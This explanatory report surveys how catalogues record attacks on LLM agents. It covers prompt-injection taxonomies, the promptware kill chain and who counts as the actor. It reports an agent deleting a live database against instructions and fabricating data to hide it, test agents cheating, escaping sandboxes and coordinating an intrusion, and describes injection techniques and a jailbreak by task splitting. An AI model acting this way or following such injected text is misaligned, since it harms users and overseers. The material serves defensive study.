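# Catalogues of attacks on LLM agents: how they record actors, prerequisites, impact and evidence of real-world use

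## Attacks on LLM agents and the lists that record them

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses which tools to call and acts on the results. People use agents to read their email, browse the web, run code and query company databases. Security researchers have found many ways to make an agent act against its user's interests, and several organisations now keep public catalogues of these attacks, with a fixed set of fields for each entry. Many entries involve some form of prompt injection, which means placing instructions in a model's input so that the model does what the attacker wants. An entry may describe a general method, a flaw in one product or a specific incident. The evidence for it ranges from a researcher's test to documented harm.

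### How an agent works and how an attacker gets in

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes an agent as a loop in which software sends a model a prompt and processes the output. If the output names a function and its inputs, the software calls the function and puts the result into the next prompt. These functions, or tools, may include a web browser or a code interpreter, and some agents also have a memory. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on input from 23 experts, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) distinguish agents from other AI systems by what people delegate to them. A conventional system gets a task, often one that takes a single exchange, while an agent gets a goal and takes many steps towards it. They regard this as a difference of degree, but it matters when investigating a failure. A single input and output may explain a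 conventional system's failure, but the cause of an agent's failure may lie anywhere in a long run of reasoning steps, tool calls and memory reads.

Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name "prompt injection" for a trick that Riley Goodside had just published. Goodside asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to translate English text into French. The text was an instruction to ignore the directions and output a taunt, and GPT-3 output the taunt. Willison traced the weakness to developers joining their own instructions and the user's text into one string. He compared it to SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a username box and poorly written code pastes them into a query. Programmers can defend well against SQL injection by sending the query and the data separately. Willison hoped for a similar defence in language models, but in April 2023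 he added that it looked very hard, and perhaps impossible, on their current architecture. NIST also attributes the weakness to generative models combining the channels for data and instructions, which lets an attacker who can write the data influence what the system does.

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is usually the system's own user, such as someone using a chatbot, and enters the instructions into the model's input. In an indirect prompt injection, the instructions arrive in content that the agent reads while doing its work, such as an email, a web page or a tool's response. The indirect attacker is a third party, and NIST points out that in many cases the user is the one harmed. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on applications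 built for the study. An attacker can plant the text on a public page and wait for a search to retrieve it, or email it to the victim. The victim need not see the text. When a user opened a page beside Bing Chat's sidebar in the Edge browser, instructions on the page affected the model even though they were invisible to the user.

An injected instruction can do some damage even when the model only produces text, for instance by slanting a summary or recommending a phishing site. Giving the model tools lets the attacker reach more. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes three ways the instruction can alter an agent's tool use: it can change which tool the model selects, which values the model passes to the tool, or how the model interprets the results of earlier calls.

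An email assistant can search a user's mailbox and send messages from it, which a stranger who emails the user cannot do. But the stranger's text enters the same prompt as the user's request, so if it steers the model, the stranger is in effect working with the user's permissions. NIST notes that no current mitigation offers full protection, and that designers may therefore assume that injection is possible wherever a model processes untrusted input. They can, for example, divide the work among several models with different permissions.

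Whether a sentence is an attack depends on its context as well as its wording. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026), a study involving Microsoft's Security Response Center, gives the example of a document with a line asking the reader to send the finished report to an address. An agent asked to summarise the document should treat that line as part of the material and not act on it, but if the user has asked the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the line is a legitimate command. The study therefore classifies an injection together with the user's task and the system in which it occurs. A useful catalogue entry also needs to record some of that context.

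### One attack written out as an entry

In an invented example, a company gives its staff an email assistant that can search the mailbox and send messages. A stranger emails an employee an ordinary question about an invoice. Below the question, the stranger adds a line in white type on a white background, instructing any assistant that reads the message to find the most recent contract and forward it to an outside address. When the employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant retrieves the message, and the hidden line enters the model's prompt. The model outputs a search command, then a command to send what the search found, and finally a normal-looking summary.

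A catalogue with four fields might record the case like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Actor | An outsider who knows the employee's address and has no account with the company |
| Prerequisites | The assistant reads mail from unknown senders. It can search the mailbox and send messages without the employee's approval. The employee makes a request that leads it to open the message. The model follows the hidden line and no filter stops it. |
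| Impact | A confidential contract reaches the attacker |
| Public demonstration | A researcher made the attack work on the shipped product, using a test mailbox, and published the method. Nobody has reported a real victim. |

The first three fields describe a possible attack, and only the fourth records something that someone has done, in this case one success in one set-up.

The entry would be different if the sender worked for the company. Chang and colleagues use a similar pair of cases, in which the system trusts mail from inside but not from outside. A defence that limits what untrusted sources can make the system do would hamper an outside sender but might not affect an inside one. The entry would also change if the assistant had to ask before sending anything, because the attacker would then need another way to get the contract out, perhaps an image that the chat window loads from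 the attacker's server.

The invented case closely resembles EchoLeak, an attack that researchers disclosed in June 2025. They showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything malicious. A later academic paper on EchoLeak has "real-world" in its title, but Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, code the attack as demonstrated and not as realized, because they found no documented harm to a customer. The "real-world" label is also defensible, because the attack exploited a real flaw in a real product.

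### Four kinds of list

Technique knowledge bases describe methods of attack rather than individual incidents. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, maintains the best-known one for AI, ATLAS, which is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older framework for conventional cyberattacks. MITRE (2023) bases ATLAS on both observed attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams (testers who play the attacker). The invented email attack would come under MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection*, which has direct, indirect and triggered forms. In the triggered form, a user's action or a system event sets off the instructions. MITRE's *Indirect* defines the indirect form as malicious prompts that reach the model through a separate data channel, without mentioning a product or date. The theft of the contract would come under a second technique, exfiltration through an agent's tool calls,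 which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists as an addition. ATLAS serves both testers planning red-team exercises and defenders setting priorities. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports a new filter for defenders that sorts techniques by maturity, a grade of the evidence behind each.

Vulnerability records are narrower. MITRE also operates Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), according to its *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024). CVE gives each flaw a unique identifier so that everyone who tracks or repairs it can refer to the same thing. EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711. Pustozerova and colleagues list three more that concern agents: CVE-2025-53773 in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant; CVE-2026-21520, known as ShareLeak, in Microsoft's Copilot Studio; and CVE-2026-24307, known as Reprompt. The records suit vendors who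 have to fix a product and defenders who have to find out whether their company runs it. A flaw can have an identifier without any documented victim, as EchoLeak does.

Incident registries collect events. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, covers AI failures of every sort and groups public reports of the same event into one incident. One incident is the hijacking of a GPT-3 Twitter bot that a recruitment start-up had set to answer every mention of remote work. Twitter users soon got it to make threats against the president. The reports filed under this incident include Willison's own post (AI Incident Database, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, 2022). Kumar and colleagues at the software company Anaconda built the Agent Incident Registry (AIR), which covers only agents and similar autonomous systems and holds 487 records. Its fields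 include how the attack got in, whether the agent itself acted and whether anyone suffered harm. They built it mainly so that people who design tests can compare their test cases with publicly known events. They disclose that their employer sells agent-security products, a conflict of interest that bears on what they collected and how they coded it. MITRE's AI Incident Sharing, launched in September 2024, is a different type of registry, through which trusted contributors exchange anonymised reports.

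Risk lists are the broadest of the four. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes short rankings of the main dangers for developers and managers. *Skill-Inject* (2026) reports that OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications ranks prompt injection first. In December 2025 OWASP added a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, with codes such as ASI01 for Agent Goal Hijack and ASI06 for Memory and Context Poisoning. The email attack fits ASI01 because a stranger's text redirects what the assistant does. Each item on a risk list is a category, so thousands of other possible attacks would fit ASI01 too. Kumar and colleagues attach OWASP's codes to AIR's records as a search index, and warn against treating them as a measure of severity or real-world risk.

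One attack on one product can thus appear in all four kinds of list, and readers use its entries for different purposes. A defender with a limited budget wants to know which attacks are likely against systems like hers. The invented entry gives her reason to check whether her own assistant can send mail without approval, but she can't tell from one success on a test mailbox how often attackers try this or how often it fails. A tester needs the prerequisites in enough detail to reproduce the attack. A published demonstration may provide that, even if nobody has used the attack on a real victim.

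Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that harm triggers this duty and a compromised system alone does not. EchoLeak and the other three flaws therefore fall outside Article 73 unless they lead to harm of the kind the Act defines, so a complete list of such flaws could contain nothing that a provider had to report under that article.

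Pustozerova and colleagues find an extensive academic literature on attacks against AI systems and agents, but relatively few documented incidents in operation. A catalogue that draws on both will hold entries backed by very unequal evidence, often recorded in the same format. The evidence for each entry determines whether it can be used to set defenders' priorities, design test cases or inform regulators about harm.

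## What one entry in a catalogue stands for

The same attack can be correctly counted in several ways. Suppose the stranger in the invented email attack sends the same message to 500 employees at 20 companies that use the same assistant, and 12 of the assistants forward a contract. A technique knowledge base gains no entry if it already lists indirect prompt injection and exfiltration through tool calls. A vulnerability database gains one entry, for the flaw in the assistant. An incident registry could gain 12 entries, one for each theft, or one entry for the whole campaign (a series of linked attacks by the same attacker). Counting the steps of each theft (delivering the message, searching the mailbox, sending the file) would give 36.

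The size of a catalogue therefore means little unless we know what one entry stands for. An online index called *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* has an advertised total of more than 7,000 entries, while AIR has 487. The index covers generative AI as a whole, not only agents, and its table has a column for CVE numbers, so some of its "incidents" may well be product flaws. The difference between the two totals is not evidence that AIR missed thousands of events.

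### How AIR arrives at 487 records

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 source channels, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' disclosures, academic demonstrations, threat intelligence, and press and court records. They found 602 candidates, many of them different reports of the same thing. They linked candidates that shared an identifier, source or quotation, matched in vendor and date, or had similar titles, and a curator checked every proposed link. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records.

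Every record needed at least one source that the team could retrieve, with a verbatim quotation establishing the event or the flaw. The team keeps another 52 leads that lacked such support in a separate quarantine, outside all the statistics. Without the merging, AIR would have 602 records, and including the unsupported leads would bring the total to 654, about a third more than the 487 in the version frozen on 5 September 2026. The team reviews the live registry weekly.

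A record in AIR may stand for an event, a campaign, a distinct vulnerability or a coordinated advisory, so the 487 records don't all represent the same kind of thing. A campaign gets one record, however many victims or malicious files it involves. If a researcher publishes a flaw and criminals later exploit it, the attacks get their own record only if they have a separate source and raise a separate question about whether anyone was harmed. Under these rules, the 12 thefts in the invented campaign would make one record, and an earlier disclosure of the same flaw could make another.

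The rules stop heavy press coverage from inflating the total, but they also hide differences in scale. One AIR record concerns a research demonstration with more than 30,000 authentic downloads, another involves 11,908 working credentials, and a third involves an attacker's code running on 16 people's machines without their consent, yet each adds one to the total. Kumar and colleagues warn against assuming that each record represents the same number of people affected. Counting downloads or credentials instead would not solve the problem, because neither is the same as counting victims.

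### Sorting attacks by their text, their production or the risk

A catalogue's compilers also have to decide which entries belong together. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, sort prompt injections by how the text works on the model. Their taxonomy, PIAtlas, starts from a fixed request, such as sending meeting notes to an outside address, and asks what else in the text an attacker can change to make the model comply. They arrive at six classes:

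- **Instruction manipulation** changes the command itself, for example by cancelling earlier instructions.
- **Structural spoofing** makes the text look as if it came from a trusted source, for example with a fake system tag.
- **Obfuscation** disguises the wording, for example by encoding or translating it, so that filters miss what the model can still read.
- **Social engineering** gives a reason to comply, such as an order from the boss.
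- **Scenario framing** places the request in a fiction, a game or a special operating mode.
- **Output coercion** dictates the form of the response, for example by forbidding a refusal.

Damianakis and Psounis's six classes divide into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Each class applies to a stretch of text, so one attack can belong to several classes. In AgentDojo, a test suite for agents, one attack puts its message inside an "information" tag, signs it with the user's name and asks the model to do another task first. This message belongs to three classes because the tag is structural spoofing, the false signature is social engineering and the added task is instruction manipulation.

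They also merged 20 public datasets into a collection of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. Much of the collection comes from competitions, and in two of them only about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective, so the total is not a count of working attacks. A language model assigned PIAtlas labels to 8,663 reusable attack templates, and its labels closely matched the first author's on a sample of 300.

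Benchmarks supplied 4,663 of the templates. Instruction manipulation appeared in 99.2% of these, structural spoofing in 35.3% and social engineering in 29.5%. The percentages for all six classes add up to 191 because a template can belong to more than one class. The figure for instruction manipulation is high almost by definition, since a plain command counts as one. The other figures depend on who wrote the attacks. Obfuscation appeared in 5.4% of the benchmark templates but in 69% of a sample from an email-attack competition, where entrants could adjust their text to the defences.

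PIAtlas deliberately leaves out how the text reaches the model, what the attacker wants and how the attacker found the wording. It would classify the hidden line in the invented email as a plain command, whether the type was white on white or black. That suits a tester who wants a varied set of attack texts, but a defender also needs to know how the text got in. Damianakis and Psounis classified 13 publicly disclosed incidents and found that in many of them the decisive trick was how the text was delivered.

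Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, counted papers instead. They searched Google Scholar by hand with two queries, stopped on 20 October 2025 and selected 37 papers on prompt injection attacks. They then sorted the papers by how the attacker produces the payload, their term for the injected text:

- In 23 papers the attacker relies on rules of thumb. Sixteen of these use templates written by hand, three have another language model write the text, and four hide instructions in an encoding or a file's structure.
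- In 14 papers an algorithm searches for text that works. Six of these use gradients, which show how a change to the text would affect the model's output. The other eight use genetic or sampling methods, which try many versions and learn from the results.

The gradient methods require access to the model's internals, which someone attacking a commercial assistant usually lacks. Sorting attacks by how they were produced therefore indicates something about the attacker's resources, which PIAtlas does not. But it groups a forged system tag with a fake plea from the boss if a person wrote both. PIAtlas separates those two, and usually files a string produced with gradients under obfuscation because of how it looks.

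The finding that 14 of 37 papers use optimisation is a count of publications. The share of attacks that use it may differ, because one paper may contain a single attack or hundreds. Some of the papers are also not about agents. Wang and colleagues included attacks on plain language models and on applications such as translators, because an attacker could also use them against an agent.

OWASP sorts by risk. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, introduced ten categories as a response to incidents and insisted that the risks were not theoretical. They named an example for six of the ten, among them EchoLeak for goal hijacking. As EchoLeak has no documented victim, "not theoretical" here covers demonstrations as well as attacks that did harm. Kumar and colleagues turned the ten names into tests that they could apply to AIR's records:

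| Code | Category | What a record must show |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 | Agent Goal Hijack | An attacker's text redirects the agent's goal, decisions or actions |
| ASI02 | Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely, within its permissions |
| ASI03 | Identity and Privilege Abuse | Abuse of credentials, identity or delegated authority |
| ASI04 | Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A hostile or compromised plug-in, package, model or other component |
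| ASI05 | Unexpected Code Execution | Code runs by a route that should not have allowed it |
| ASI06 | Memory and Context Poisoning | Corrupted stored or retrievable material affects later behaviour |
| ASI07 | Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Interference with a message between agents |
| ASI08 | Cascading Failures | A fault spreads beyond the place where it began |
| ASI09 | Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A person relies on wrong or deceptive output and takes the harmful action |
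| ASI10 | Rogue Agents | An agent acts harmfully or deceptively outside its intended function or authorised scope |

ASI04 is based on where the problem came from, ASI05 on what happened and ASI08 on how far it spread, so a single event can fit several categories. The invented email attack fits ASI02 as well as ASI01, because the assistant misuses a mail tool it has permission to use. ASI10 need not involve an attacker. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the example of Replit, whose coding agent reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes.

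Overlap of this kind is the usual case in AIR. Kumar and colleagues found 451 records within the scope of OWASP's list and gave them 964 codes, an average of 2.14 each. Only 101 records carry a single code. Adding up the ten category totals would give 964, more than twice the number of records. For any two categories A and B, the number of distinct records is

records in A or B = records in A + records in B − records in both.

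If 60 records carried ASI01, 50 carried ASI02 and 40 carried both, there would be 70 records, not 110, because adding the two counts includes 40 records twice. With ten categories, correcting for overlap also means accounting for records with three or more codes, so readers can't calculate the total from the category counts alone.

AIR marks one code in each record as the main one. Counting only those codes would bring the sum back to 451, but it would discard the other 513, and the result would depend on which code the curator or the coding rules had put first. In 175 of the records, the rules assigned all the codes without an earlier label from the curator.

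### The promptware kill chain

In conventional computer security, a kill chain divides an intrusion into stages so that defenders can look for places to stop it. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to prompt injection. They argue that the term "prompt injection" now covers attacks that behave more like malware. They call these attacks promptware and divide them into seven stages.

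1. **Initial access** is the prompt injection itself. The attacker's text enters the material that the model processes.
2. **Privilege escalation**, or jailbreaking, gets the model past a limit that its training or its developer's instructions would otherwise impose.
3. **Reconnaissance** uses the model to find out which files, tools and services it can reach. A conventional attacker usually does this before breaking in, whereas here the injected text sets it off afterwards.
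4. **Persistence** keeps the instructions available beyond one exchange. They may lie in an email or document that the application might retrieve again, or in the assistant's long-term memory, which feeds into every later conversation.
5. **Command and control** lets the attacker send new instructions to an assistant that is already compromised. It requires persistence and an application that fetches material from the internet.
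6. **Lateral movement** carries the attack to other agents, applications, devices or users.
7. **Actions on objective** are what the attacker wanted all along, such as stolen data, a money transfer or control of a computer.

Attackers may skip or combine stages. Brodt and colleagues offer the model as an aid to thinking, not a strict classification. They apply it to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The table below breaks down two of them, an attack on Google Assistant through a calendar invitation and one on ChatGPT through its memory. The last column shows how many of the 36 cases include each stage.

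| Stage | Calendar invitation (2025) | ChatGPT memory (2024) | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Instructions in the invitation's title | Instructions on a web page | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The text recasts the assistant as an agent for opening links | The text overrides earlier instructions | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | None | None | 1 |
| Persistence | The invitation stays in the calendar | The instructions enter long-term memory | 17 |
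| Command and control | None | ChatGPT fetches new orders from numbered pages on GitHub | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The assistant opens Zoom | None | 11 |
| Actions on objective | Zoom streams video of the victim | The attacker obtains the user's data | 36 |

In the calendar attack, the text also tells the assistant to wait until the user types something like "thank you" before opening the link. This delay can defeat a defence that stops an agent from changing its plan just after reading untrusted material, because the action comes in a later exchange.

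The 36 cases contain 136 entries if each step is counted separately. EchoLeak accounts for four of these, although it is one record in AIR and one vulnerability in CVE. Brodt and colleagues call a single attack with several steps a "campaign", whereas in AIR the word means a series of attacks recorded together.

### Whether attacks have grown more complex

Brodt and colleagues conclude that attacks used to have two or three stages and now routinely have four or more. They report at least 21 cases with four or more stages in their paper's abstract, but at least 15 in the introduction. Their table lists 22, of which 13 have four stages and nine have five. The figure of 15 matches the number of such cases from 2025 and 2026 alone. None of the 36 cases has more than five stages.

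None of the three cases from 2023 had at least four stages, compared with seven of 12 (58%) in 2024 and 15 of 21 (71%) in 2025–2026. The average number of stages rose from 2.7 to 3.8 and then to 4.0. Most of the increase therefore came between 2023 and 2024, and the 2023 figures are based on only three cases. At the 2024 share, about three fewer cases in 2025–2026 would have had at least four stages. The maximum has stayed at five stages since March 2024, when researchers demonstrated the email worm Morris II.

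The result also depends on how Brodt and colleagues code the stages. They count an email that stays in a mailbox as retrieval-dependent persistence, which adds a stage to EchoLeak and eight other cases. They count no such stage for Greshake and colleagues' attack on Bing Chat, although a poisoned web page can also stay in place for a long time. Leaving out this weaker form of persistence reduces the number of cases with at least four stages from 22 to 17. The share of such cases still rises, from five of 12 in 2024 to 12 of 21 afterwards, but part of the original increase comes from researchers turning from browsing chatbots to assistants that read mail and documents. Brodt and colleagues connect the wider range of outcomes to the greater permissions of newer applications. An attack may gain a stage because the product can do more, even if the attacker is no more skilled.

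The selection of cases is a larger problem, because Brodt and colleagues chose ones they considered prominent. These include academic papers, demonstrations on commercial products and at least one event in which money was transferred. Their table has columns for the date, the target and each of the seven stages, but none for whether an attacker used the method on a real victim. Researchers or security companies published all nine of the five-stage cases, and Ben Nassi, one of the kill chain's authors, co-wrote the papers behind three of them. Researchers naturally extend one another's demonstrations, and a trend in their work may not match what criminals do.

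A shorter essay of the same title, by Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), compares these attacks to Stuxnet and NotPetya, malware that damaged real targets. But its two worked examples, the calendar invitation and Morris II, are research demonstrations, and neither includes reconnaissance or command and control.

Brodt and colleagues single out a much simpler event as the first real financial impact of promptware. In November 2024 someone persuaded Freysa, an AI agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over about $47,000, on the 482nd attempt. They call this a heist, but "theft" may be the wrong word, because the news report they cite describes a hacker who "wins" the money. Their table gives it three stages, as many as the attack on Bing Chat in February 2023.

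## The actor: who attacks, who acts and who is harmed

In the invented email attack, a stranger intends the theft, the assistant searches the mailbox and sends the contract, and the employer suffers the loss. A single "actor" field could name the stranger, because he meant harm, or the assistant, because its action did the damage, but either entry would leave out the victim.

As Pustozerova and colleagues explain, security reports usually describe a malicious actor who exploits a weakness in a system and harms its operator. With agents, the victim may be the user, the operator or a company that has never used the agent, and sometimes there is no attacker. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore distinguish security, which protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, from safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system. Some of the best-known agent incidents are hard to classify as either.

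### What an attacker's position makes possible

A report often shows how hostile text reached an agent but not who wrote it. A catalogue can still record the attacker's relationship to the agent. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) presents ROGUE-AI, an automated system that collects reports of agent incidents and rebuilds many of them as tests. The paper's labels for the attacker are content author, component supplier, interlocutor (someone in conversation with the agent), owner and none.

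An outsider can attack an agent by writing a web page, an email or a support ticket that it will read, without needing an account on the victim's system. MITRE (2026) describes how researchers at the security company HiddenLayer attacked OpenClaw, an AI assistant, in this way. Their web page imitated the control markers that structure OpenClaw's exchanges with its model, which led the model to call a tool that could run commands without restriction. The resulting script added instructions to future system prompts, which let an attacker send new commands from a remote server. Outside attackers are limited because they have to write the text in advance and usually can't see how the agent responds.

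A malicious user can see the responses and try again, as did the person who won Freysa's money on the 482nd attempt. His gain depends on whose permissions the agent uses. Tricking an assistant into opening files achieves little if it can open only his own, but a customer-service agent with its own account may be able to open every customer's file. Pustozerova and colleagues want reports to state, for each tool call, whether the agent acted as a particular user or under a separate identity.

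An insider, such as an employee or contractor, starts with a valid account and writes through channels that the system trusts. An agent may carry out an insider's dangerous instruction exactly as given. Pustozerova and colleagues note that whether this counts as a security incident depends on the threat model, meaning the assumptions about whom the system must resist. The labels in ROGUE-AI have no separate value for insiders, so an employee who sends a poisoned email would be labelled a content author, as a stranger would.

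The publisher of a tool or package supplies a component that the agent loads. One malicious component can reach everyone who installs it, and its code may do harm without manipulating the model. The publisher can also offer a harmless version, wait for users to approve it and then change it. Wang, Alam and colleagues class a component as untrusted whether it was malicious from the start or changed later.

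Many entries list researchers as the actor, but researchers attack from one of these other positions. HiddenLayer's researchers, for example, attacked as content authors. They could also choose the set-up and repeat the test, which a criminal may not be able to do. An entry that lists only "researcher" as the actor shows where the evidence came from but not who could repeat the attack.

### AIR's four causal roles

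The Agent Incident Registry has a field for whose action led to the consequence. Kumar and colleagues assign each of the 487 records to one of four causal roles:

| Causal role | Meaning | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | The agent took the consequential step | 380 |
| AI as target | Someone attacked or exposed the AI system itself | 69 |
| Human acted on output | A person relied on what the system produced and took the step | 36 |
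| Elicitation only | Someone obtained a response, and nothing further happened | 2 |

The agent acted in 78% of the records. This figure includes cases where an assistant fetched a web address and leaked data in the request, provided no person made a choice in between.

AIR records how an event became public in a separate field, the disclosure class. It distinguishes attacks and attempts observed in the wild, safety failures without an attacker, responsible disclosures of flaws, and research demonstrations. Kumar and colleagues keep this field apart from the causal role because neither determines the other. For example, three research demonstrations mentioned earlier have different causal roles. The agent acted in the one with the attacker's code on 16 people's machines, the AI was the target in the one with 11,908 working credentials, and people acted on a model's output in the one with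 30,000 downloads. With a single field, a reader looking for cases where agents did damage would also get leaked credentials and people following bad advice.

The causal role does not identify the attacker. The role in the invented email attack would be "agent acted" whether a stranger or a colleague wrote the message. AIR's field for the initial route gives a better clue. Indirect prompt injection suggests that the attacker is a content author, direct injection suggests a user, and a malicious component suggests its publisher. But the route falls under "other" in nearly a quarter of the records.

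It can be difficult to determine even who acted. Kumar and colleagues flag 113 records as debatable. Of the 380 agent-acted records, 315 are uncontested, so 65 of the flagged records are in that group and the other 48 are among the remaining 107. An agent may therefore have acted in as few as 315 cases or as many as 428, depending on how the disputes are resolved.

The labelling in ROGUE-AI points to the same difficulty. Two language models from different vendors labelled the incidents independently, and Wang, Alam and colleagues measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The models agreed most on the attacker's position (0.88) and least on whether an agent's decision had caused the harm (0.65). A third model then relabelled 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 of which were originally labelled as having no attacker.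 It agreed with the original labels on whether there was an attacker in 66 of the 72. These checks compare models that read summaries, so they can't reveal errors in the underlying reports.

News reports can misidentify who acted. One headline reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Wang, Alam and colleagues found the contradiction because they compared each news story with the most detailed source available.

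### Replit: a deletion without an attacker

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was using Replit's coding agent. According to OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an automated monitor of AI incidents in the news, the agent ignored explicit instructions not to alter code, deleted a live database and fabricated data to cover up the error. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. There was no attacker, and the agent's own commands harmed SaaStr.

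The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page lists the company as both developer and deployer (the party that puts a system into use) in this incident. This helps readers identify who could have prevented the deletion, but Replit was not an attacker. In AIR's scheme, the case is a safety failure in which the agent acted. Kumar and colleagues rate the agent as semi-autonomous because it was working on a task from its user but issued several consequential commands without approval for each.

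The Replit deletion doesn't belong in a count of attacks. It involved no injected instructions, and counting it might lead readers to conclude that a filter for them would have helped. But leaving it out would omit a case that can teach defenders as much about what an agent should be allowed to access as many attacks can. The agent had access to the live database and could delete it without confirmation, and an attacker who hijacked such an agent could use the same access. When Wang, Alam and colleagues later rebuilt the case, current models still deleted the live data in about half of the sessions.

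An entry of this kind should also distinguish "no attacker" from "attacker unknown". In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) divide the possible causes of an incident into system properties, contextual causes such as prompt injection, and cognitive errors such as misunderstanding a request. A deletion by a hijacked agent may look the same from outside as one by an agent that misunderstood its user, so they recommend that developers and deployers keep activity logs and details of the agent's tools for investigators.

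### Hugging Face: an intrusion by agents under test

An intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, shows the difference between an unknown attacker and no attacker. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026, calling it a "campaign", as quoted in Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026). According to ElcomSoft, a software company, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent system had carried out the intrusion but not which model was behind it or who was operating it. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. A careful catalogue entry would have read "attacker unknown" on 16 July and "no outside attacker" after OpenAI's announcement.

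OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills in sandboxes, closed environments meant to have no internet access. According to an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, summarised by Wang, Alam and colleagues, some agents had tasks with no solution. They tried to cheat using a store of software packages inside OpenAI, and while doing so discovered that there were agents in other sandboxes. One agent opened a message board and asked for help. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks and says the models were running with reduced safeguards.

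The public databases record the case differently. AI Incident Database's *OpenAI Models Reportedly Compromised Hugging Face Production Infrastructure During Cybersecurity Evaluation* names OpenAI as developer and deployer. It lists both Hugging Face and OpenAI as harmed parties, since the agents also compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. It does not list a Modal Labs customer that, according to a Reuters report filed under the incident, the agents also compromised.

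The OECD's monitor has at least two entries on the Hugging Face intrusion, and they give different causes. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (OECD, 2026) attributes it to a malfunction during testing, while *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (OECD, 2026) attributes it to "misuse and malfunction". Misuse normally implies that someone misused the system. The second entry also dates the intrusion to 22 July, six days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Software wrote both explanations, so the disagreement may not reflect anyone's considered view, but a search for misuse would still return only the second entry.

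A catalogue could name the agents as the attackers, but that raises the question of what they intended. The law firm Lowenstein, writing about the evaluation incidents of 2026, considers it important whether an agent understood that its targets were real, but says that this alone would not settle legal intent. A catalogue could instead name OpenAI. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from the security company Recorded Future, emphasizes how the operator ran its systems. OpenAI could be responsible for the failure without having intended the intrusion, so its name belongs in a field for the operator. The agents belong in the field for who acted, and the catalogue can list the attacker as "none identified" without judging what goes on inside a model.

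This was an attack on Hugging Face by any ordinary standard, since the intruder reached internal datasets and credentials and moved through several clusters of machines. Listing it as an attack on an agent would wrongly suggest that someone had hijacked the agent. But if every catalogue of agent attacks left it out, a company that runs no agents might not learn that other people's agents could break into its servers.

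### The espionage campaign: an agent as the attacker's tool

The third case was a planned attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. MITRE explains that the operators split the work into separate tasks and used personas and crafted prompts to get past the model's safeguards.

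Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80–90% of the operational work, with people stepping in at a few decision points. The AI Incident Database's *Chinese State-Linked Operator (GTG-1002) Reportedly Uses Claude Code for Autonomous Cyber Espionage* includes press reports in which outside researchers question that figure. The dispute affects how much of the damage to attribute to the agent's actions, but not who intended the damage.

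The database lists GTG-1002 as the deployer, Anthropic as the developer and the targets as the harmed parties. The attacker fits the deployer field because it was operating the agent. The stranger in the invented email attack neither built nor ran the assistant, so none of the three fields would clearly fit him.

The campaign involved two kinds of attack. The operators first manipulated Claude Code into ignoring its safeguards, which is an attack on an agent by a malicious user. They then used it to break into other organisations' systems. A catalogue of attacks on agents should record the manipulation as the attack and the intrusions as its consequence. If it recorded the whole campaign as attacks on agents, readers might think that 30 organisations had lost control of their own agents.

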